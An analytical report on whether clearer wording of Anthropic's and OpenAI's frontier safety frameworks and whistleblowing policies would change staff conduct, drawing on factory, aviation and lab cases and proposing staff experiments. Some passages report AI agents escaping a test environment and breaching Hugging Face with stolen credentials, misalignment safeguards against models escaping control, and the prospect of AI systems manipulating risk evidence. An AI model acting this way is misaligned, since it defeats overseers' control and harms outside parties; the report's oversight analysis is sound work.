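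Those outcomes are much closer to a safety policy's purpose than comprehension or stated intentions are. Under-reporting is also less likely to explain the results than it would be after a slogan, since workers who are more involved in safety should have less reason to conceal an accident. But the experiment tested collaboration, so it isn't evidence that a warmly worded policy would have the same effect.

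Bangladeshi law already required factories to have safety committees through which workers could raise concerns. Boudreau (2023) tested whether enforcement by buyers increased compliance. She worked with 29 multinational clothing companies, which enforced the requirement at a randomly chosen half of 84 supplier factories. Compliance rose in those factories, although the law was the same for all 84.

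### The missing bolts at Boeing

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four bolts that should have secured it were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and the company had no record of its removal.

Clearer wording could prevent such an omission if workers don't realise that opening a door plug counts as a removal. The procedure could use that example and name the person who must create the removal record. Boeing could test the new version by giving mechanics several jobs and asking which need a removal record. If they already know the answer, the wording is not the problem.

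If the record of a removal is missing, better wording in other documents does little to help the next team. Mechanics who install the cabin wall may follow their own instructions without knowing that someone has removed the bolts behind it. A bright tag on the opened plug would warn them even if nobody had updated the computer record. The factory could also require an inspector to see the bolts before anyone covers them.

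Staff who understand a procedure may still not report a fault because they fear retaliation. A mechanic might notice a missing record but say nothing because the aircraft is late and his manager punishes delays. He needs the power to stop work without being overruled by his manager, and protection afterwards. To check whether that protection works, the company could compare the pay, shifts and promotions of people who stopped a job with those of similar colleagues who did not, over time.

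## What do AI labs' safety frameworks ask of their staff, and how clearly?

AI labs' frontier safety frameworks contain few instructions as concrete as those in a good procedure for closing a door plug, which names the bolts to fit and the record to create. Most of the concrete instructions they do contain are for executives rather than engineers.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which followed in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. This comparison covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, although Google DeepMind has a similar document, the Frontier Safety Framework.

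| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report every three to six months | A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which reviews test results |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names |
| Who oversees them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A committee of the board |
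| What other staff can see | The full Risk Report for at least 200 employees, a lightly redacted one for most others | A summary of test results, on request |
| How staff report a breach | Anonymously or by name, with a choice of recipients | Through a separate Raising Concerns Policy |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models, checks major contracts and receives reports of non-compliance. The officer also decides what the policy means, so an engineer who finds a sentence in it unclear can ask that officer.

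Neither framework obliges ordinary staff to report anything. OpenAI writes that any employee "can raise concerns", and Anthropic promises to maintain a process for reports. An engineer who sees a colleague skip a test and keeps quiet does not violate either framework, although other internal policies may require her to report it.

Anthropic makes more detailed promises than OpenAI to people who report. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the report is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company also promises to protect those who report from retaliation, update the board every quarter and not use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. It gives no deadline for an investigation beyond "promptly". OpenAI promises in its framework to investigate and take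 corrective action, but covers recipients, anonymity and retaliation in the separate policy.

Anthropic also has a separate reporting policy. It expanded the reporting channels in February 2026 and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover illegal conduct and other misconduct. An employee who thinks a Risk Report misleads the public may not know which policy applies, so the informal route could be more useful to her than a friendlier invitation to report.

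### What the latest revisions changed

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". The goals in its published safety roadmap are also "not hard commitments".

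The July revision reduced some employees' access to unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic previously promised to share them with all staff who have regular clearance, but now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. The company explains that it is growing and that some of the information is highly sensitive. This matters because the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out something important.

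OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had its largest test in August 2026, when the company decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused aspects of development over safety for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that the model met the Critical threshold.

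A specific trigger and action may have made the pause more likely, but OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident, though the incident had shown they were urgent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. No new version appears to have come out by early December.

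OpenAI has described some of its newer practices elsewhere. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that companies should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects the model reaching the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

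An automatic stop works even if nobody on shift has read the policy, but a manual stop, like the cord on a Toyota assembly line, depends on someone knowing when to use it and feeling free to do so.

### A small text comparison

We can judge how clearly the frameworks are written by comparing three matched passages from the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework. The first defines the threshold at which a model gives people with basic training too much help with chemical or biological weapons. The second lists the safeguards for models that reach it. The third describes what happens to reports of non-compliance.

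The counts treat a hyphenated word as one word, words joined by a slash as two, and an abbreviation as its letters read aloud. Each table entry or bullet point counts as at least one sentence. The counts exclude list numbers and references to appendices. "Will", "must" and "require" count as firm verbs, and "may", "aim" and "expect" as hedged ones.

| Passage | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Reading Ease | Firm verbs | Hedged verbs |
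|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, Anthropic | 34 | 1 | 76 | −16.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold, OpenAI | 38 | 1 | 81 | −12.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards, Anthropic | 98 | 3 | 184 | 14.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Safeguards, OpenAI | 16 | 2 | 34 | 18.9 | 2 | 0 |
| Reports, Anthropic | 147 | 6 | 257 | 34.1 | 7 | 1 |
| Reports, OpenAI | 50 | 2 | 110 | −4.7 | 2 | 0 |

All six passages score far below 60, Flesch's minimum for plain English, and three are below zero. Anthropic's passage on reports is the easiest to read. It is also more specific than OpenAI's, because it states who receives a report and when the board hears of it.

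The two thresholds have similar scores but give the reader different information. OpenAI specifies a baseline, the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic gives an example of the person it has in mind, someone with an undergraduate science degree. Neither company gives the engineer who runs the test a pass mark. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will be decisive. OpenAI sets indicative scores for its automated tests but leaves the final decision to "holistic judgment".

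The passages on safeguards show why counting firm verbs can mislead. OpenAI's has no hedges, but it requires safeguards against misuse to meet a "High standard", and the appendix on that standard gives only examples, which OpenAI warns readers not to treat as a definitive list. Anthropic's passage has two hedges, but an engineer could learn more from it because it names the protections, including filters at least as robust as the company's first set and rewards for people who find ways around them.

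The scores are also fragile. One extra syllable would lower the score of OpenAI's safeguards passage by 5.3 points (84.6 ÷ 16), more than its lead over Anthropic's. Choosing other passages could change the ranking, and counting verbs would treat "we will aim to" as partly firm. The scores also can't show whether engineers agree on what a framework requires, but Diver's test with hypothetical cases could.

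### A readable phrase with two meanings

A commitment can have a good readability score and still be ambiguous, as one of Anthropic's corrections shows. Version 3.0 of its safety framework set a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research, described as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Without the dates, that phrase has a Reading Ease of 69.8, which counts as plain English. But readers noticed that it could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic acknowledged this when it clarified the text five weeks later.

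An example that Anthropic added shows how much the two meanings differ. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Under the first meaning, two years of progress happen in one year, and the gain is 9 × 9 = 81 times. Under the second, researchers become twice as productive. If this doubles the pace of progress in algorithms while computing power grows as before, the gain is 3 × 9 = 27 times. An engineer who relied on the second meaning could raise the alarm at a third of the gain Anthropic had in mind.

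Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. The definition now includes a sentence of more than 90 words, which scores far below zero for readability but clarifies points that the short phrase left open. The company still describes the threshold as difficult to put into practice. In 2024, Anthropic found four instances in which it had fallen short of its policy, and ambiguity contributed to two of them.

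An editor could split some of that long sentence without losing precision, by putting each condition on its own line and moving the example next to it. But they would first need to know which meaning Anthropic intended, as Michie and Johnston found with the guideline on schizophrenia.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having reached the High level for cybersecurity. Critics accused the company of breaking its own framework. The dispute was reportedly about one condition in the framework's table of requirements for each level.

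For cybersecurity at the High level, the listed safeguards include protection against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This protection applies to large-scale use inside the company. The list sets no other condition, so the critics took the protection to cover every model at that level.

The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, refers to models that could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI reportedly replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the protection only for models that also had this ability. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it.

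The critics' reading fits the layout better, because an engineer checking which safeguards to apply would look in the safeguards column. But OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, since a model that can't act alone for long is less able to escape control. Another table in the framework adds to the confusion. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category, but this appears in the row about long-range autonomy.

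As early as April 2025, the outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger safeguards of this kind and expressed uncertainty about whether the High level triggered them.

Plainer words alone would not have prevented the dispute. Consider two invented instructions about the misalignment safeguards:

- "Apply them even if the model can't work alone for long."
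- "Apply them only if the model can work alone for long."

Both sentences have 11 words and 15 syllables, which gives them the same Reading Ease score of 80.3. Only the first requires the safeguards for a model that can't work alone for long. Either sentence would have settled the question before the release.

The Frontier Governance Framework, published three months after the dispute, did not settle it. It repeats the High threshold for cybersecurity almost word for word as "Tier 2", but has no column listing the safeguards for each tier. The ambiguous condition is gone, but readers still cannot tell from the framework which safeguards apply.

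### Who are the frameworks for?

Frameworks that few employees could apply may still suit their main readers, who are outside the company and need to know what it has promised and who is responsible. OpenAI wants accountability "so that the public, governments, and our industry peers can trust" that it follows the Preparedness Framework. Much of Anthropic's policy consists of recommendations to other developers, and the company expects outside reviewers to comment on its Risk Reports.

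Regulators have joined the audience. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The main provisions are as follows:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Safety chapter of the EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Required of large developers, with material changes published within 30 days | Required of large developers from January 2027 | Full text to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
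| Keeping to it | Required, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Required, with fines | Required of companies that sign the code |
| Informing staff | Notice of their rights to employees who work on severe risks | No specific duty | Yearly notice of the policy on whistleblowing |
| Protecting people who report | Ban on retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | Mainly left to general employment law | Commitment not to retaliate |

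SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of the most serious incidents. A product engineer who discovers the same risk may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires monthly updates on the investigation for people who use the anonymous channel, which is more than either company promises in its framework. These updates make it harder for a company to ignore a report, though they don't guarantee a good investigation.

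The EU code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It also comes closest to addressing whether staff understand what they are supposed to follow. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff understand the framework, know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. Even these self-reports would be more informative than a readability score.

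### Does the law encourage vague wording?

A company that must keep its promises has a reason to make fewer of them or to make them vaguer. If it promises to test its models every three months and finishes three days late, the breach is easy to prove. If it promises to test them "regularly", a regulator would have to argue about what the word means. The vaguer promise is safer for the company but less useful to the engineer who has to schedule the test.

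OpenAI's two documents may be an example of such caution. They define their highest levels for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons in nearly the same way. But the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53, omits the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development. The newer Frontier Governance Framework rules out deployment if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. Its legal department oversees updates to this document.

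The pattern is consistent with legal caution but doesn't prove it. The newer document also had to satisfy two legal systems, and it covers risks, such as harmful manipulation, that OpenAI is still developing methods for. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI doesn't present as its legal framework, still contains the firmest promise.

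Anthropic gives a different reason for its most important retreat from firm promises. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate documents, so its policy can use "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning instead of a statutory definition, which may have made the policy easier to read.

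Legal risk can also give companies a reason to write precisely. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a company has good reason to worry that critics or prosecutors will interpret an ambiguous rule against it. A careful lawyer might remove a promise, but might also insist on stating exactly when it applies.

Separate documents can confuse staff even if each one is clear. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An accident that could kill 200 people would meet the second threshold but not the first, and an engineer shouldn't have to work out which one applies before she tells anyone.

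### The documents staff may actually use

OpenAI's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan is probably closer to what such an engineer needs. OpenAI says the plan has definitions suited to "operational decision-making" and procedures for judging an incident's severity and deciding whom to notify. It lists "employee escalation" as one of several ways the company might learn of an incident. The public framework is also only a summary of the safety and security framework that OpenAI keeps for EU purposes.

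The companies say much less about how they teach staff to use these documents. OpenAI mentions regular training for employees and contractors, but as a measure against insider threats, and doesn't describe what it covers. Anthropic promises to review its implementation of the policy regularly and to commission an outside review about once a year. The outside review will check whether the company followed its main procedures, so it will measure compliance, but mostly that of the people who run those procedures.

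If staff work from internal plans, checklists and software that blocks forbidden actions, a better-written public framework will barely change what they do. The wording of the incident plan could matter a great deal, especially to someone using it for the first time late at night. Outsiders can't judge that wording, but OpenAI could test it by staging incidents and measuring how long employees take to notify the right person.

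## Would different wording change conduct inside AI labs?

No published study appears to have tested whether the wording of a framework or reporting policy changes what staff at AI labs do. Evidence about their conduct comes from lapses labs have disclosed, disputes that became public and a few surveys. This evidence shows some of the ways labs fall short of their commitments, and so whether clearer wording might have helped, but not how often they do so.

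### Why labs have fallen short

The most detailed account is from October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company listed four lapses and judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

| Lapse | Anthropic's explanation | Would clearer wording have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | The extra time improved the tests, and the policy defined the interval ambiguously | Partly |
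| Staff replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy | The policy was ambiguous about whether this required an update | Yes |
| Some tests left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities | None, but the company now tracks such gaps | Probably not |
| Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin in the policy | Existing techniques could not predict the margin with confidence | No |

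Ambiguity contributed to two of the lapses, but clearer wording would have prevented only one. With a clear definition of the testing interval, the team would have known it was late, but it would not have had three more days. Anthropic clarified the definition and also extended the interval to six months. Clearer wording could not have helped staff with the safety margin, because nobody knew how to do what was required.

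The list is biased because Anthropic was reviewing itself, and it may omit conduct that a stricter reader would call a lapse because the policy could be read as allowing it. In an online discussion called *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a reader who went back to the original text on autonomy still found it "a bit confusing".

Anthropic's log of updates, which runs to May 2026, lists no further lapses but does list changes to the rules. In May 2025 the company narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, a revision it called minor. It activated the safeguards for such models that month, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of the 2026 rewrite. Staff who met the narrower standard complied with the policy, although the same work might have violated the earlier version.

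Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a similar change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define warning-sign tests for the next level of danger before it trained models at the current one. The later policy had general thresholds for that level but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic has a defined process for changing its commitments, including board approval. That process makes the change legitimate under the company's own rules, but it also means Anthropic changed the commitment deliberately, not because staff misunderstood it.

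OpenAI's public record consists mostly of incidents and accusations. The Hugging Face breach began in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment. In an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) say OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Chief executive Sam Altman conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked.

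In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Two days later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a system for disclosing unexpected model behaviour and included six reports from the previous six months. Those reports describe what models did, so they don't show whether staff followed the Preparedness Framework.

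Apart from the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, ambiguous wording played no obvious part in these later events. They resulted from weak technical containment and from leaders' decisions about what to promise, change or publish. Deadline pressure may also have contributed, but there is rarely public evidence of it because companies have little reason to disclose it.

### What happens when lab staff speak up

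In one clear case, a text influenced whether lab staff spoke up. In 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements that would have indefinitely barred them from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount that after the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them.

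*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign an agreement restricting what he could say, even though he had nearly $2 million at stake. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. The agreements influenced people because of the money attached to them, so a friendlier version with the same penalty would presumably have silenced about as many.

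OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns after that episode. In 2025 it was still the only one of six leading AI companies to have done so, according to a campaign post, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. None of the major AI companies published data on whether their reporting systems worked. The campaigners also interviewed current and former employees, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's system. Clearer wording could help staff know about and understand the system, but it probably wouldn't make them trust it.

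Anthropic has since published its policy on reporting breaches of its framework. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said they protect people who report in good faith, even if those people can't be certain that a violation occurred. These are the companies' descriptions of their own rules, and they don't show whether staff have used the rules or been harmed by using them.

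Staff surveys could help, but the available figures are weak. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

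The outcome is self-reported past behaviour. The headline figure is broader than the article's title suggests because the question covered concerns about a model's capability or accuracy as well as its safety. Someone who kept quiet in a meeting may have told a manager afterwards. "AI workers" include many people who have never worked at a company with a frontier safety framework.

AIWI has a better-targeted survey but does not appear to have published the results. AIWI invites staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymous questions about barriers to speaking up and how their company handles concerns. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. Because responses are anonymous, AIWI has to check indirectly that respondents are insiders, for instance with questions that only insiders should be able to answer. People with a grievance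 may be keener to take part, while the most frightened may stay away, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

### Cases from 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining staff draw their own conclusions.

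A larger dispute followed in the autumn, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' joint letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. According to Koch's article, Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

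Outsiders can't tell whose account is right. If both sides are sincere, they disagree about what OpenAI's policy allowed a researcher to tell an evaluator, and a more specific rule might have prevented the dispute. OpenAI calls the policy clear, and it could test this by describing the three researchers' actions, without names, to a random sample of staff and asking which actions broke the rules.

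OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues about two weeks before the firings (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). However the process is worded, staff can now compare it with the firings. The three researchers fear that the company's communications about their dismissal have made staff less willing to disagree openly. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured staff's willingness to speak before and after.

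Other people went public as they left or afterwards. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a warning about the technology, and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. The colleague's agreement suggests that at least some people at Anthropic feel free to voice such views while they work there. In October David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, criticised its culture and called for standards like those of the nuclear industry (WBHP, *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken*, 2026).

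Public cases can't show how well internal channels work in general, because they include only people who went outside their company. AIWI examined six named whistleblowers in technology and AI and found that all of them had tried internal channels first. Employees whose managers fixed the problem, or who gave up, would not appear on such a list.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) has the same difficulty with a larger set of cases, from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It recommends that a government programme offer whistleblowers money, protection and anonymity. All three change what happens to a person who reports, so they fit the evidence from the Hamburg game and the Bangladeshi clothing company better than they fit the idea that a warmer invitation is enough.

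### Which evidence carries over?

Most experiments on codes asked people about choices they could make themselves, such as whether to accept a ticket to a race. At an AI lab, a few executives decide whether to release a model or pause its training, and they can also propose changes to the rule. Compliance can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. The company studies are relevant here mainly for their findings on the example managers set. The most relevant factory evidence is Boudreau's trial, in which enforcement by outside buyers raised compliance with an unchanged law.

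Evidence about wording is more relevant to the staff who run the tests, if they are still employed to do so. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company disputes this and says the team remains.

An engineer can guess that hiding a failed test is wrong, just as employees in the anti-bribery policy experiment could guess that bribery was. But engineers need the policy to know which safeguards a model requires at a given threshold, or whether replacing a test requires a policy change, so the null result for bribery policies is weak evidence on these points. The Dutch doctors, who followed clear recommendations more often than vague ones, and workers who look up the steps for filling a rail car are better comparisons. Both cases suggest that specific instructions could help, although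 neither study shows that wording was the cause.

Mistakes may also stay hidden longer at a lab than in a factory. A worker notices at once that a bolt won't tighten, but a test that misses a dangerous ability looks just like a test of a model that doesn't have it. The closest factory case is Boeing's door plug, where nobody noticed the missing bolts until the aircraft was in the air. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Staff who get so little feedback depend more on written instructions. A lab that rewrites those instructions will also struggle to find out whether the new version works, much as Edmondson struggled to count drug errors.

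Lab staff can have more to lose by speaking up than people in most of the workplaces that researchers have studied. They may risk $2 million in shares, which few nurses do. There are also few frontier labs, so fear of blacklisting is reasonable even if nobody keeps a list. Oelrich's comparison of intended and actual reporting suggests that people responding to vignettes underestimate such fears. Research staff at the company behind the TenCon experiment were also less willing than others to report misconduct, though that finding concerned theft and bribery. The hospital evidence applies best to labs, because it involves experts of unequal rank who must challenge each other about technical risks. It suggests that inviting staff to object does little unless senior people respond well to the first objection.

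Many people join a lab's safety team because they are worried about the technology, so they may need less persuasion than a clerk who has never thought about fraud. They may want to know exactly what the company has promised, whom they can talk to and what would count as a breach.

### When the rule keeps changing

The participants in the experiments on codes read one fixed text, whereas Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, an average of one every 34 days after the first. Some changes were small, but staff had to find out which ones affected them. The refinery and chemical workers whom Sasangohar and colleagues interviewed complained instead that procedures were out of date. Their experience still suggests that people stop consulting a document if they can't rely on it. A short note listing what each group of staff must now do differently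 would probably help more than a polished new edition.

Frequent changes may also affect how binding a rule seems. In a personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone at Anthropic writes that the company had always been able to revise its policy, but that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself. If staff had that impression, the firm tone of the earlier versions had led them to expect more than the text guaranteed. They may have seen the 2026 rewrite as a broken promise, even though the policy allowed it.

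*Employee Reactions to Company Policy Change* (2026), a registered experiment, will test how people react to such a reversal. The researchers plan to recruit up to 250 full-time workers online. Participants will learn that a manager has either abandoned or strengthened a commitment to sustainability, and has justified the decision on either business or moral grounds. The main outcome is how honestly they then fill in a timesheet on which overstating their work raises their own bonus and lowers a partner's. The researchers expect an abandoned commitment to damage participants' trust in the organisation and so lead them to cheat more.

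The researchers planned to start on 31 August, and the registration contains no results. With 125 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between abandoned and strengthened commitments only if it were at least 0.35 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2 ÷ 125)). Testing whether the justification changes that effect means comparing four groups of about 62, which could reliably detect only an interaction of at least about 0.7 standard deviations. The test of wording is therefore likely to be inconclusive unless the interaction is very large.

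The participants will also have no history with the manager. An engineer who joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause might react more strongly than a stranger reading about sustainability, or might accept the company's reasons because they know the people who gave them.

### Work that AI agents do

AI agents now do much of the coding and testing that the frameworks govern. In its current policy, Anthropic anticipates a stage when AI systems do much of the research behind its risk assessments. It warns that it would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

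We can't infer how AI agents respond to a safety policy from studies of nurses, managers and chemical workers. An agent can receive the whole policy at the start of every task, so it doesn't have to be persuaded to open the document. It has no shares to lose and no career to protect, but it can still act against the policy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task, and the company's failure was in containment and monitoring.

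A lab could test two wordings on AI agents thousands of times in a day. The results would be useful for writing instructions to the model tested, but they might not hold for its successor, and they wouldn't show how staff respond. Staff are also moving from following procedures themselves to noticing when an agent has departed from one and stopping it. Toyota's cord, which workers pull to flag a problem and stop the line if necessary, is the best example of this in the factory evidence.

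### Is it worth rewriting the frameworks?

The best argument for rewriting is that specific rules help people object. If the framework requires a test every six months, an engineer can point out that seven months have passed. Specific rules also help Anthropic's staff tell whether a concern counts as a breach covered by its reporting policy. Ambiguity contributed to two of Anthropic's lapses and to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, and correcting a sentence takes little effort.

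This argument supports making the wording more specific, mainly in the few passages that staff have to act on. It does not depend on readability or warmth.

The best argument against rewriting is that most of the known failures had other causes. Leaders narrowed rules through the proper process, delayed disclosures or fired people in disputed circumstances, and they did not need a plainer summary. A precise promise can also be short-lived. Anthropic concluded from its 2024 lapses that its policy needed more flexibility, and the safety margin it could not measure shows why. If a lab makes a rule more exact than its science allows, staff will either break it or wait for the next version.

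Rewriting commitments could even do harm if it replaced a more useful measure. If a lab publishes a friendly new guide to raising concerns but does not explain what happened to last year's concerns, the guide may persuade new employees to take a risk that longer-serving colleagues know to avoid.

On balance, labs have good reason to clarify a handful of operational rules but little reason to rewrite their safety commitments as a whole. The rules most worth clarifying are those that have already caused trouble, such as those on which safeguards apply at each threshold, when changing a test requires approval, and what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

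### A test with two summaries

A lab could find out whether wording matters by writing two summaries of its framework and randomly assigning each staff member to read one. Both would have to describe the same duties, but one might use the framework's own language while the other states who must do what and by when. Before the experiment, the officials responsible for the framework would have to agree on the correct answers to a set of scenarios, such as whether an engineer who replaces a faulty test needs approval. If they can't agree, the lab has found an ambiguity in the framework.

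The number of people needed in each group depends on the shares that the lab wants to tell apart:

n = 2 × 2.8² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two shares and d is the difference between them. As in the earlier calculations, 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. Suppose that 50% of staff answer a scenario correctly with the old summary and 60% do so with the new one:

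n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 0.10² = 388

The lab would need about 390 people per group, or 780 in total. It could use fewer by giving each person ten scenarios and comparing average scores. If those scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, 98 people per group would be enough to detect a ten-point difference.

This test measures knowledge. For real reports, suppose that 2% of staff file one in a year with the old summary and 4% do so with the new one:

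n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.02² = 1,141

To detect a doubling in the share of people who report, from 2% to 4%, the lab would need about 1,140 people per group, or 2,280 in total. Nothing in the research on wording suggests that the new summary is likely to have such a large effect. To detect a rise from 2% to 2.4%, the lab would need about 21,000 people per group, which is more than several labs could supply even if they combined their staff.

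Colleagues will also show each other their summaries. The lab could limit this by assigning whole teams rather than individuals, but teammates tend to answer alike, so each additional person adds less information. This multiplies the required number of people by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is team size and r is the correlation between teammates' answers. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so the single-question scenario test needs about 560 people per group instead of 390.

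Drills would be a useful compromise between quizzes and real reports. With staff's general consent, the lab could plant a harmless fault in a test run, such as a missing approval, and record who flags it. This measures behaviour, and the lab knows how many faults there are to find. If 30% of staff flag the fault with the old summary and 45% do with the new one, about 160 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. A planted fault may be less frightening to report than a real one that embarrasses a vice-president, so the drill would be a better test of whether staff notice faults than of whether they dare to report them.

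### What embedded evaluators could measure

Both companies now have outsiders who could help run such a test. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators could keep the list of who read which summary, score the answers and publish the result even if disappointing.

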